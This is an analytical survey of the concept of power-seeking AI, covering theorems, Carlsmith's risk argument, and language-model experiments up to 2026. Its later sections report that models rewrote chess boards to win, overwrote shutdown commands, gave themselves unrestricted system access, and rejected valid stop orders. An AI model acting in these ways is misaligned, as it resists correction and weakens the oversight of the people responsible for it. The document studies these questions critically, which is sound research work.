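# "Power-seeking AI" in government reports, developer documents and scientific assessments, 2021–2026

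## What "power-seeking" means and how its adoption can be traced

In writing on artificial intelligence, power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, influence or options because they help with whatever other goal a system has. Someone who doesn't know what she will want in ten years still has a reason to save money, because it will help with nearly anything she might want. Some researchers expect something similar of AI systems that make plans. Almost any large task is easier with more computing power, wider access and nobody able to switch the system off, so a system might seek these things even if nobody asked it to.

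The idea predates the term "power-seeking". Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 listed goals that would serve many kinds of agent, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that the concept of power plays little explicit role in either text, and that most of the listed goals fit under it. After 2021 the term spread from a few research texts into company safety documents, international scientific assessments and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It is hard to judge whether readers of these documents took it for a technical finding or a speculation, partly because people use the term to make quite different claims.

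### A theorem, a premise and a test result

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about idealised agents, which always choose the best available action in a finite, fully specified world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains that "power" in the theorem is a technical term for an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. It measures roughly how well the agent could expect to do from a given situation, averaged over the goals it might have. Under the theorem, for most ways of rearranging the rewards among outcomes, a situation that leaves more options open gives at least as much power as one that leaves fewer. The proof does not involve any real AI system or any humans for the agent to overpower. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek power in this sense in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.

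*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes a much stronger claim as part of a six-step argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. It holds that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and very damaging ways, which is a forecast about systems nobody has built yet. Thorstad separates the reasoning behind such forecasts into three claims that are easily confused: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He uses money to show how these claims differ. He has plenty of use for it and hopes to collect his salary every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

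Carlsmith had already considered the comparison with humans and drew a different lesson from it. Most people do not devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company because the likely return is too low for the effort, but they would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. On this view, much human restraint reflects how hard power is to get, and getting it becomes easier as an agent becomes more capable. Carlsmith grants that ethics restrains people too, so the question is whether an advanced AI system would have scruples strong enough to hold when power was easy to get. A document that goes straight from "power is useful for many goals" to "AI will try to take over" skips that dispute.

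Researchers also use "power-seeking" to describe behaviour in a test. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven language models as administrators of an isolated Linux computer. It defined power-seeking as any attempt to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task required. One example task is to create an account called "auditor" with read-only access to the system's logs. A model would count as power-seeking if it also rewrote the permissions file to give itself unrestricted access without a password. After correcting for errors by the automated judges, the paper estimated rates of power-seeking from 0 to about 5 percent per model.

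The judges flagged excess actions whether or not the model's written reasoning gave a purpose for them. So the part of the definition that says the system takes resources *because* they help with something else is the researchers' interpretation. Other tests use the term differently. The scoring rubric in *Cortex* (2026) grades a model's written answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they express a desire for power, and a model can earn the top grade without taking any action. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that experimenters often measure power-seeking as a tendency to evade human control or to beat humans by illegitimate means, with refusal to shut down as one proxy.

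Summerfield and colleagues also distinguish propensity, what a model tends to do, from capability, what it can do. The distinction matters for any document that reports a test. For example, when Azarm and colleagues explicitly prompted models to seek power, their method detected it every time. This confirmed that the method worked, but it is not evidence of what the models do without such a prompt.

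Evidence for one of these claims is of little use in judging the others. A power-seeking rate below 5 percent on a Linux machine does not refute a forecast about far more capable systems, and a theorem about ideal agents cannot tell us how often any model on the market seeks power.

### Ideas that are easy to confuse with it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals. It is the usual reason for expecting power-seeking, and writers do not always distinguish the two. Summerfield and colleagues explain instrumental convergence under the heading "Power-seeking". Carlsmith uses "instrumental convergence" for a narrower hypothesis, that capable planning systems with faulty objectives will by default seek power in unintended ways. It is also possible to accept instrumental convergence without expecting power-seeking.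 Tarsney reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts some convergent goals but doubts that power-seeking is among them.

Misalignment is a conflict between a system's goals or behaviour and what its developers, users or society intend. A system can be misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith's example is an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the system does not try to hack into more computers or to stop engineers from removing it. A system with sound objectives could also seek power, because it would still have reasons to acquire some kinds, and Carlsmith notes that the objectives themselves can specify which kinds are acceptable.

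Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Power-seeking is one way this can happen. The EU's code, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists power-seeking behaviour as one possible source of the risk, along with deception, self-replication and several others. Loss of control can also happen without power-seeking. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system that is merely unpredictable, and also the passive case, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

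"Loss of control" is also a vague term, "poorly defined to date" according to a policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026). On a broad reading, it includes a chatbot getting around one of its guardrails, so a mention of loss of control is weak evidence that the writer had power-seeking in mind.

Some documents also discuss people who use AI to gain power for themselves. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) covers this under market concentration, including possible manipulation, censorship and control by a few companies or governments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats it as misuse, outside its section on power-seeking. Uuk and colleagues likewise caution that they do not mean political or economic power in the everyday sense. Searching a policy document for "power" returns all of these senses, as well as many references to electricity.

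A document can discuss any of these subjects at length and never adopt the term "power-seeking".

### The questions put to each document

The scheme used here to classify documents is this report's own, and no published coding manual lies behind it. It puts four questions to every text:

1. Does it use the word, or only the idea?
2. Does it assert the claim, attribute it to researchers, or hedge it?
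3. Whom does it cite?
4. Does any test, threshold or duty depend on it?

A search for the term has to cover "power-seeking", the unhyphenated "power seeking" that both *Cortex* and *The AI Risk Spectrum* use, and verb forms such as "seek power". Establishing that a document lacks the term requires searching its whole text. Identifying the idea takes more judgement. A passage counts as containing it if it describes resources, influence or survival as useful for some further goal. A statement that a model resisted shutdown does not count on its own, because the model might have done so for another reason, such as a muddled instruction.

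Hedges qualify different things. "May" usually concerns whether something will happen, while "limited evidence" concerns how much is known. Uuk and colleagues grade evidence on a scale from "speculative" to "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", and reserve "speculative" for very low-quality evidence or studies that contradict one another. They rate loss of control "weakly plausible" overall and state that this is not an estimate of probability, so the phrase does not mean "unlikely".

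The citation shows which claim a document has evidence for, which may differ from the claim in the sentence that cites it. A reader can check whether the document depends on a passage by removing it and seeing whether any required test, risk threshold or legal duty changes.

An invented sentence shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that each version below carries a footnote to the theorem by Turner and colleagues.

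| Version | Invented sentence | What the writer vouches for | How far the footnote supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | "Advanced AI agents will seek power whatever their goals." | That it will happen | Poorly: the proof concerns ideal agents and "most" goals |
| Attributed | "Some researchers argue that advanced AI agents will seek power whatever their goals." | That some researchers argue this | Poorly: the sentence needs a source that makes this argument about real systems |
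| Hedged | "Advanced AI agents may seek power in some conditions, but evidence is limited." | That it could happen, and that little is known | Partly: the theorem gives a reason to think it possible, but the remark on evidence needs a review of tests |

All three versions use the word in its verb form, and none has practical consequences yet. If the hedged version continued, "Developers must therefore test for this before release", the most cautious version would have the largest practical effect, and the flat assertion would still have none. The scheme therefore records a document's confidence and its consequences separately. Attribution can also be less neutral than it looks. "Some researchers argue", with no mention of researchers who disagree, gives the reader only one side.

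### What wording can and cannot show

Readers can establish from a published text what its writers wrote, when, on whose authority and with what reservations. They can also compare texts to trace changes in wording. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defined loss of control as having "no clear path to regaining control". *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible".

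Comparing a document with its source can also reveal reservations that were left out. Summerfield and colleagues give an example from the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's tests and risks. The system card became famous for the claim that GPT-4 tried to hire and deceive a worker on the TaskRabbit website to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model, which could not do so itself.

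Readers usually cannot tell from a report's published text alone what officials believed, though minutes, successive drafts or interviews might settle it. A committee may choose the word "may" because its members disagree, or because the document uses it throughout. A drafter who accepts the whole argument might still avoid "power-seeking" because it suggests ambition. Carlsmith himself suggested that "options-seeking" might be less misleading. Verbs such as "want" and "try" raise the same difficulty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes an AI system that manages a company's supply chain and might gather resources because doing so works, without wanting them as a human would. Summerfield and colleagues object that such language often credits models with beliefs and goals that the experiments have not established. When an official report mentions a model that "tried to gain power", its writers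 may have chosen the verb carefully or taken it from the paper they were summarising.

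## The theorems and the argument that policy documents drew on

Later documents cited two very different texts on power-seeking. They are a mathematical paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues and Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. Both titles include the word "power", but the texts use it in slightly different senses.

### The theorem's setting

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addressed a dispute that had involved little mathematics. Some researchers expected highly intelligent agents to seek power in pursuit of almost any goal, while others suspected these researchers of projecting human instincts onto machines. The preprint became a conference paper in 2021.

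Its setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The model has finite lists of states and actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads from each state. The agent can always observe its current state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count, from almost nothing when γ is near 0 to nearly as much as immediate rewards when γ is near 1.

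Normally a researcher fixes the reward function and looks for the best policy. Turner and colleagues fix only the environment and let the reward function vary. They then define the power of a state as follows:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *s* is the state, *D* is a probability distribution over reward functions *R*, and *V\** is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards if *R* were its reward function. The formula averages *V\** over all the reward functions in *D*. It subtracts *R(s)* because the agent gets that reward for already being in *s*. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is a property of a position in the environment, regardless of which agent occupies it.

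### A choice between one end state and three

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to an end state, A, where it stays forever. Right leads to a junction, from which it can go to B, C or D and stay there. The agent is perfectly patient, so only the reward of its final state matters.

The power of each position can be calculated by treating every state's reward as an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. At A the agent has no choice left, so its average reward is 1/2. At the junction it can pick the best of three states, and the highest of three such numbers averages 3/4. Going right therefore gives the agent more power.

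Whether going right is *optimal* depends on how the rewards are assigned, and for most assignments it is. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In six of these, A gets the 10 and an optimal agent goes left. In the other 18, the 10 is on the right, so the agent goes right.

Turner and colleagues compare these orders to voters. An action tends to be optimal if, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many orders favour it as favour the alternative. "Most" can therefore mean as little as half of the orders, counted without regard to how likely each one is. In a footnote, they acknowledge that some orders may be more likely in practice.

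The proof depends on a symmetry. After some states swap labels, the options on one side must contain a copy of the options on the other. In this example, swapping A and B is enough. Whenever a set of rewards makes left the best choice, exchanging the rewards of A and B makes right the best choice, so at least as many sets of rewards favour right as favour left. The theorem doesn't apply if the two sides differ in a way that no relabelling removes. Irregular randomness in the environment can create such a difference.

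The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that cared only about its next step would compare A with the junction itself, one state against one, so neither would have an advantage. The version of the theorem that covers this example holds for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Another version holds at every discount rate, but it requires symmetries that are hard to satisfy.

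The result is more worrying if A stands for being switched off. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as an end state that the agent can never leave, and under most reward functions a patient optimal agent will avoid it. The paper uses Pac-Man as an example, with the usual scoring removed. Running into the ghost leads only to a "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes possible.

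These results do not follow simply from defining power as the ability to do well. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one route leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) but has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal when the rewards are random. In the remaining cases, taking that route is a detour.

The passage closest to policy concerns is an unproven conjecture in the paper's discussion that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around. The paper also says that a formal understanding of when power-seeking would disempower others is still lacking, and that its results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

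### Extending the result to less ideal agents

Nobody can compute an optimal policy for anything as complicated as the real world, so a theorem about optimal policies might have no bearing on real systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with retargetability, a property of decision procedures with adjustable settings, such as the value placed on each outcome. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead to the first set, swapping some of them around leads to the second. If *n* different swaps do this and never produce the same settings twice, at least *n* times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. At the fork, three swaps move the top reward from A to B, C or D, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6.

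Many procedures qualify, including one that ignores rewards and picks an end state at random, which would go right three times out of four. A procedure that always goes left, whatever its settings, does not qualify. "Power-seeking" therefore means very little in this theorem. The random procedure usually ends up where there are more options, but not because options would help it with anything.

Turner and Tadepalli bring in learning with the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. An early deep-learning algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room. Changing the rewards can't make it go anywhere else, so it isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem does apply to algorithms that explore better and can learn to leave. Turner and Tadepalli "speculate" that more capable training methods will generally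 be more retargetable. On this view, the reinforcement-learning agents of 2022 already had an incentive to resist shutdown but could not learn anything so complicated.

They also list cases in which their results give no cause for concern. The AI system might share human interests, not be retargetable, or be retargetable only over its immediate actions and not final outcomes.

A second gap between the theorem and real systems is that developers train a system to have some goals and not others, which one would hope removes the dangerous ones. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, by Krakovna and Kramar of DeepMind (2023), examines how far training can be expected to do this. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour during training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the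 coin was at the end of the level throughout training, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit the agent's experience. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Training leaves open what the agent would value in states it has never visited, so swapping the rewards of those states gives another goal compatible with its training. Suppose the agent is in an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and carrying on gives access to *n* states that it could revisit indefinitely. If its goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of those *n* states makes carrying on better. By the paper's count, *n*/(*n*+1) of the compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is three quarters if *n* is 3 and 99 percent if *n* is 99.

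The paper ends by listing its assumptions. The agent learns a goal, and that goal is drawn at random from those compatible with its training. States and actions are finite, the agent is patient, and rewards are never negative, so staying on never lowers its total reward. The agent also cannot get from the new situation to any state it met in training. This last assumption is severe because it means the agent learned nothing in training about any outcome it can now reach. Real systems do meet unfamiliar situations, but seldom ones from which they can reach no familiar outcome.

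### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith argues in ordinary prose, without using a theorem. His argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. He divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

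| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% |
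| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

These multiply to 5.1 percent, and Carlsmith gives his overall estimate as about 5 percent. In a note of May 2022, he raised it to more than 10 percent. He called the original figure "highly-unstable" and subjective, and said he mainly wanted to set out the argument so that people could debate it productively.

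The premises are more useful than the total. The first two rows rule out nearly half of the probability, covering cases where the systems are never built or nobody has much reason to deploy them. If a reader assumes those two premises are true, the other four multiply to about 10 percent. Many disputes about AI safety concern the third row, and someone who put it at 80 percent and changed nothing else would double the total.

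Carlsmith limited his subject to power-seeking, rather than misalignment in general, because misalignment alone doesn't imply that a system will work against the people trying to stop it. A capable system that sought power would. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup. A power-seeking system would resist, and if it were clever enough, people might never get another chance to stop it.

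Carlsmith also avoided describing AI systems as maximisers of a utility function, a single score that ranks every possible outcome. He lists this among his departures from earlier writing, along with trying to answer objections that had built up since machine learning became a leading approach. His premises require only that systems plan in pursuit of objectives. Someone who showed that real AI systems don't maximise anything would therefore have a strong reply to the theorem by Turner and colleagues, but would still have to answer Carlsmith's argument.

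### Nobody draws goals at random

We can infer an agent's likely behavior from the count of 18 orders against six only if the orders are about equally likely, and AI developers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that even a designer who tries hard may find it difficult to specify a reward function that does not encourage bad forms of power-seeking. This claim about the difficulty of design may be true, but it does not follow from the theorem.

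Thorstad illustrates the objection with an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her, but it is hardly a matter of luck that he doesn't. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of ways of assigning values to them that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. His upbringing and moral learning shaped his values, and he expects a superintelligent system with even imperfect training to learn at least that much.

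In Thorstad's other example, designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does nothing except count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available elsewhere, so most reward functions favour going in. If the count of states predicted behaviour, this would be an easy fix for the shutdown problem. A natural objection, with which Thorstad has some sympathy, is that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike. But this implies that the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, which is equally a problem for the original argument about shutdown.

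I find no answer to Dreamland in the theorem itself.

The most promising reply comes from Krakovna and Kramar, who count only the goals that training does not rule out. They still draw at random from those goals, though, so the remaining dispute is about which of them a system would actually learn.

Thorstad expects systems trained on vast amounts of human text to learn sensible goals. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave good moral reasons. This is evidence that such a model can recognise a disastrous reading of its instructions when asked about it, but much weaker evidence about how a planning system would act over a long task. Thorstad acknowledges that a system with bad goals might have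 reason to hide them.

He also objects that the theorem addresses the wrong step. A system already trying to disempower humanity would be harder to stop if it resisted shutdown, but resisting shutdown does not imply that a system has that aim.

### How much survives without knowing the goals

Thorstad reports that Dmitri Gallow, who argues against power-seeking as a convergent goal, agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering humans could close some options off, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also warns that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, the claim that power is useful is true but too trivial to be interesting.

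Tarsney offers a partial defence. He drops the assumption that agents add up rewards over time, and uses decision trees in which an agent can value the final outcomes in any way. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals, he treats all outcomes alike and rules out no set of values except indifference to everything. He proves that if one option allows the agent everything another does and something more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the option that allows more. If that option widens the possibilities in every direction, the agent will almost surely choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

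Survival comes close to meeting the first condition. A destroyed agent has only one future, and a surviving agent could usually have much the same future by doing nothing. The fork does not meet the condition, because going right means giving up A, but it would if the junction also led to A. For choices like the original fork, where the agent gains some outcomes and loses others, Tarsney's general result is only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the option with more power as the other one.

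Tarsney concedes that most real choices involve trade-offs of this sort, and shows that many options cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim that power is useful therefore has some truth but may predict rather little. He finds that it better predicts the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents in Carlsmith's fifth premise. But he still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and he is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, because the tendency to seek power may be fairly easy to train away.

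### Training by reward does not guarantee a reward-maximiser

In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", which Turner and Tadepalli cite in a footnote, Turner argues that reward is a means of adjusting a neural network during training. It changes how the network will behave in new situations, but it doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward there. A proof about the best policy for a reward function therefore doesn't necessarily hold for a system trained with that function.

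Krakovna and Kramar cite the same essay as a reason why the earlier theorems do not immediately apply to trained agents. They therefore assume that the agent learns some goal, whether or not it matches the training reward. Turner and Tadepalli do not assume that agents are optimal, but their analysis covers planning and reinforcement learning, and they say only that the results "might in some way apply" to training other kinds of network. They speculate that different rewards would instil different internal goals. A policy document about language models would need evidence for these steps, which the proofs take as given.

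### What a one-sentence restatement has to keep

OpenAI's GPT-4 system card and the International AI Safety Report both summarized this research briefly, as such documents must. The original theorem can be stated accurately in one sentence: in certain finite environments, for at least half of the ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an optimal agent does at least as well by keeping more options open.

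Dropping "optimal" turns the sentence into a claim about AI systems in general, and dropping "certain finite environments" extends it to the whole world, including the many situations that lack the required symmetry. It is more tempting to replace "ways of assigning rewards" with "goals", but readers will then naturally think of the goals that developers are likely to give a system. "Taking power from people" should not replace "keeping more options open", because that stronger claim was only conjectured.

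*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that power means a state's average value across many reward functions. It then reports only a statistical tendency. In a wide class of environments, policies that are optimal for randomly chosen rewards usually move toward states with more power.

Carlsmith's conclusion needs different caveats. A sentence citing it should say that the figure is one person's judgement of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070, and that it depends on all six premises. It should also date the estimate, which more than doubled within about a year.

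## Experiments that tested language models for power-seeking

Tests came later than the arguments. Carlsmith's report and the conference version of the theorem both date from 2021. Researchers published an early test of language models in 2022 and the most direct tests in 2026. Documents written between 2022 and 2026 could cite an experiment, but their writers had to be careful about what it had measured.

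To test whether a model would take over more computers than its work requires, researchers could ask whether it would like to, and its answer would express a wish. They could tell it to do so, or write a story that points it that way, and see whether it carried out an instructed action. Or they could give it an unrelated job and watch what it did, which would test for an uninstructed tendency. Forecasts like Carlsmith's are about the uninstructed tendency, which is the hardest to test because a language model does nothing until somebody prompts it.

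### Asking models what they want

In 2022 Perez and colleagues used language models to write test questions for language models. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, reports that the answers indicated a willingness to acquire resources, keep options open, protect existing goals and seek power. Larger models more often expressed a desire for power and for avoiding shutdown, as did models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of a model's answers). If that trend held, the problem would grow as models improved.

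These statements show at most a desire for power. Hadshar points out that a model might make them only because its training data contains similar text.

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, puts a model into text-based games and scores the choices it makes. Choosing an action in a game is closer to real conduct than answering a questionnaire, although the model still acts only inside a story. Azarm and colleagues credit the benchmark for the definition of power-seeking that they used in 2026.

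Hadshar's own review gave policy writers their first overall assessment of this evidence. She read the literature, built a database of examples and interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI. She notes that she interviewed no sceptics. She judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". She found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as written but not as intended. For example, OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets along a boat-race course, and it learned to circle endlessly, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more than finishing. She found demonstrations of power-seeking in toy environments but, as of 2023, no convincing case in a real-world system.

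She still took the possibility seriously because she considered the conceptual arguments and formal proofs strong. Her interviewees also tended to rely more on arguments than on examples. Krakovna, whose theorem about trained agents appeared that year, guessed that she gave conceptual arguments 60 percent of the weight and examples 40 percent, but said she was more or less making the numbers up. An anonymous researcher agreed that details of what current systems can do mattered little to their view.

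Hadshar summarises the paper by Krakovna and Kramar as showing that agents which learn a goal are likely to seek power. The proofs do not fully support that claim, because they depend on restrictive assumptions that her summary leaves out. A writer could safely cite her for the state of the experiments in 2023, but would need to check the proofs themselves for what they establish.

### Scenarios, and the objection to them

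By 2025 researchers were testing models that could use tools, usually in invented predicaments. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, models played chess against a very strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the positions on the board in 74 percent of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8 percent. In another, models received a request to shut down while they were working through a series of maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to.

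It is unclear whether either experiment is about power. Summerfield and colleagues discuss the chess study under power-seeking because the model wins by illegitimate means. Uuk and colleagues classify the same study as reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how performance is scored, and the data do not establish which label is right.

Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", and her trainers took it as a new phrase. Nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, who had hoped to show that his own chimpanzee could use language, later reviewed the video recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

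If researchers tell a model to achieve its goal at all costs and leave blackmail as the only way to do so, the model may blackmail only because it is following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict under a harmless cover story. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver between the two. This is formally similar to wavering between finishing maths problems and shutting down, but nobody would report it as a threat to humanity. They also compare a model to an actor playing a gangster, since the performance is little evidence of how he behaves at home.

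Some experiments also lacked a sensible baseline. The chess researchers counted certain unexpected moves as hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might equally have been playing badly.

One reply is that a control condition matters less when the claim being tested is universal. If a developer says that its model always obeys shutdown requests, a single refusal disproves the claim, even in contrived circumstances. Researchers who ran one deception experiment called it an "existence proof" and declined to draw conclusions about how often the behaviour would occur. Another reply is that a model playing a role can still do harm if it has access to real systems. Both points are sound, but neither justifies saying that models *tend* to seek power.

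Uuk and colleagues add that for the most dangerous behaviours a fully realistic test may be impossible to run responsibly, in which case weak evidence would partly reflect the limits of safe experiments. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the experiments had not shown what people claimed, but they do not claim that the danger is imaginary. They accept that models have read a great deal about human schemes for gaining power, and that agents already set themselves intermediate goals, such as downloading a software library for a coding task.

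*Instrumental Choices* (May 2026) presents a benchmark of cases in which an agent could take a useful shortcut that breaks a stated policy. The benchmark is designed to reduce the influence of role-play, ambiguous instructions and models noticing that they are being tested.

### Giving a model an ordinary job

Azarm and colleagues published their test of models as system administrators in July 2026. Each of the seven models worked through ten tasks in a single conversation, and did so ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 completed tasks. The baseline prompt contained no threat or mention of oversight. The second condition added a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of the tests. The third added a notice that somebody would review its work for shortcuts, and the fourth included both. No prompt included an instruction to acquire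 anything, so this test comes closest to measuring whether models seek power without being told to.

An automated judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks (1.8 percent), and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. The judge flagged 7 tasks (1 percent) under the threat of termination alone and 14 (2 percent) in the baseline, whereas the threat should raise the rate if models seek power to protect themselves. The researchers warn that they had little statistical power to detect small effects.

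The rates for individual models need more explanation than the average does.

| Model | Corrected power-seeking rate | Resistance to goal modification (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.00 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for 24 of the 51 flags. It could see the names of upcoming tasks and often started on them without being asked, guessing what they required. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its flagged behaviour to hallucination or incompetence. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the correction for its average error does not fix this problem, because it lowers nearly every model's rate by the same amount, about half a percentage point. The highest rate in the study is therefore also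 the least convincing.

The last column records resistance to goal modification, which the headline rate leaves out. During some runs, the researchers sent a security alert ordering the model to abandon its task, with a verification code that the model had received at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts as attempts to trick it, because they arrived as messages from the user. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs and asked for a signed message, although no system for signing messages existed. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately from power-seeking, yet their definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight and resisting termination. If refusing a valid stop order counts under that definition, the result is much less reassuring than the abstract suggests. However, suspicion of unexpected orders is desirable in a system administrator,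 and the models' stated reasons were about whether the order was genuine.

The threat conditions were similarly ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.6 checked its pass rate and went back to repair earlier failures, openly stating that it did so to stay above 70 percent. The researchers call this self-preservation, but the model was also doing what it was asked to do in the warning.

The judge flagged harder tasks more often. It flagged 8.7 percent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1 percent of those that took five or fewer. This difference may be another effect of Gemini's hallucinations, and four of the other models did not show it.

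Azarm and colleagues list further limits. They reviewed only a sample of the tasks the judge had labeled harmless, and assumed the rest were harmless too. They tuned the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator privileges where this was standard practice. They checked the judge with explicit prompts, which gives little evidence of whether it would catch a subtle case.

### Combining many tests into one score

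*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested 13 models on 29 tasks. It divides the risk of loss of control into misaligned motive, capability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring. Power-seeking is one of five motives. The others are self-preservation, curiosity, favouring AI over humans, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety).

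Huang and colleagues measure power-seeking with two sets of questions. The first has 1,000 multiple-choice items adapted from those of Perez and colleagues, in which the model has no particular task and can choose an option that gives it power. Huang and colleagues describe this as a preference for power as an end in itself. The first set therefore measures a stated wish, not the instrumental power-seeking that the theorem and Carlsmith's report are about. The second set, which has 400 items, is closer to the instrumental kind. The model plays an agent and writes plans over several turns, under increasing pressure. It scores higher the earlier and more spontaneously its plans gather resources or increase its own power, but it never has to carry out a plan.

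Power-seeking scores were intermediate and varied considerably between models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huang and colleagues considered it well aligned in this respect. Models generally scored higher for sycophancy and favouring AI, many of them at about 0.5 or above. In three Qwen models tested with extended reasoning on and off, reasoning raised the average score across all five motives, not power-seeking alone, by 18 to 33 percent.

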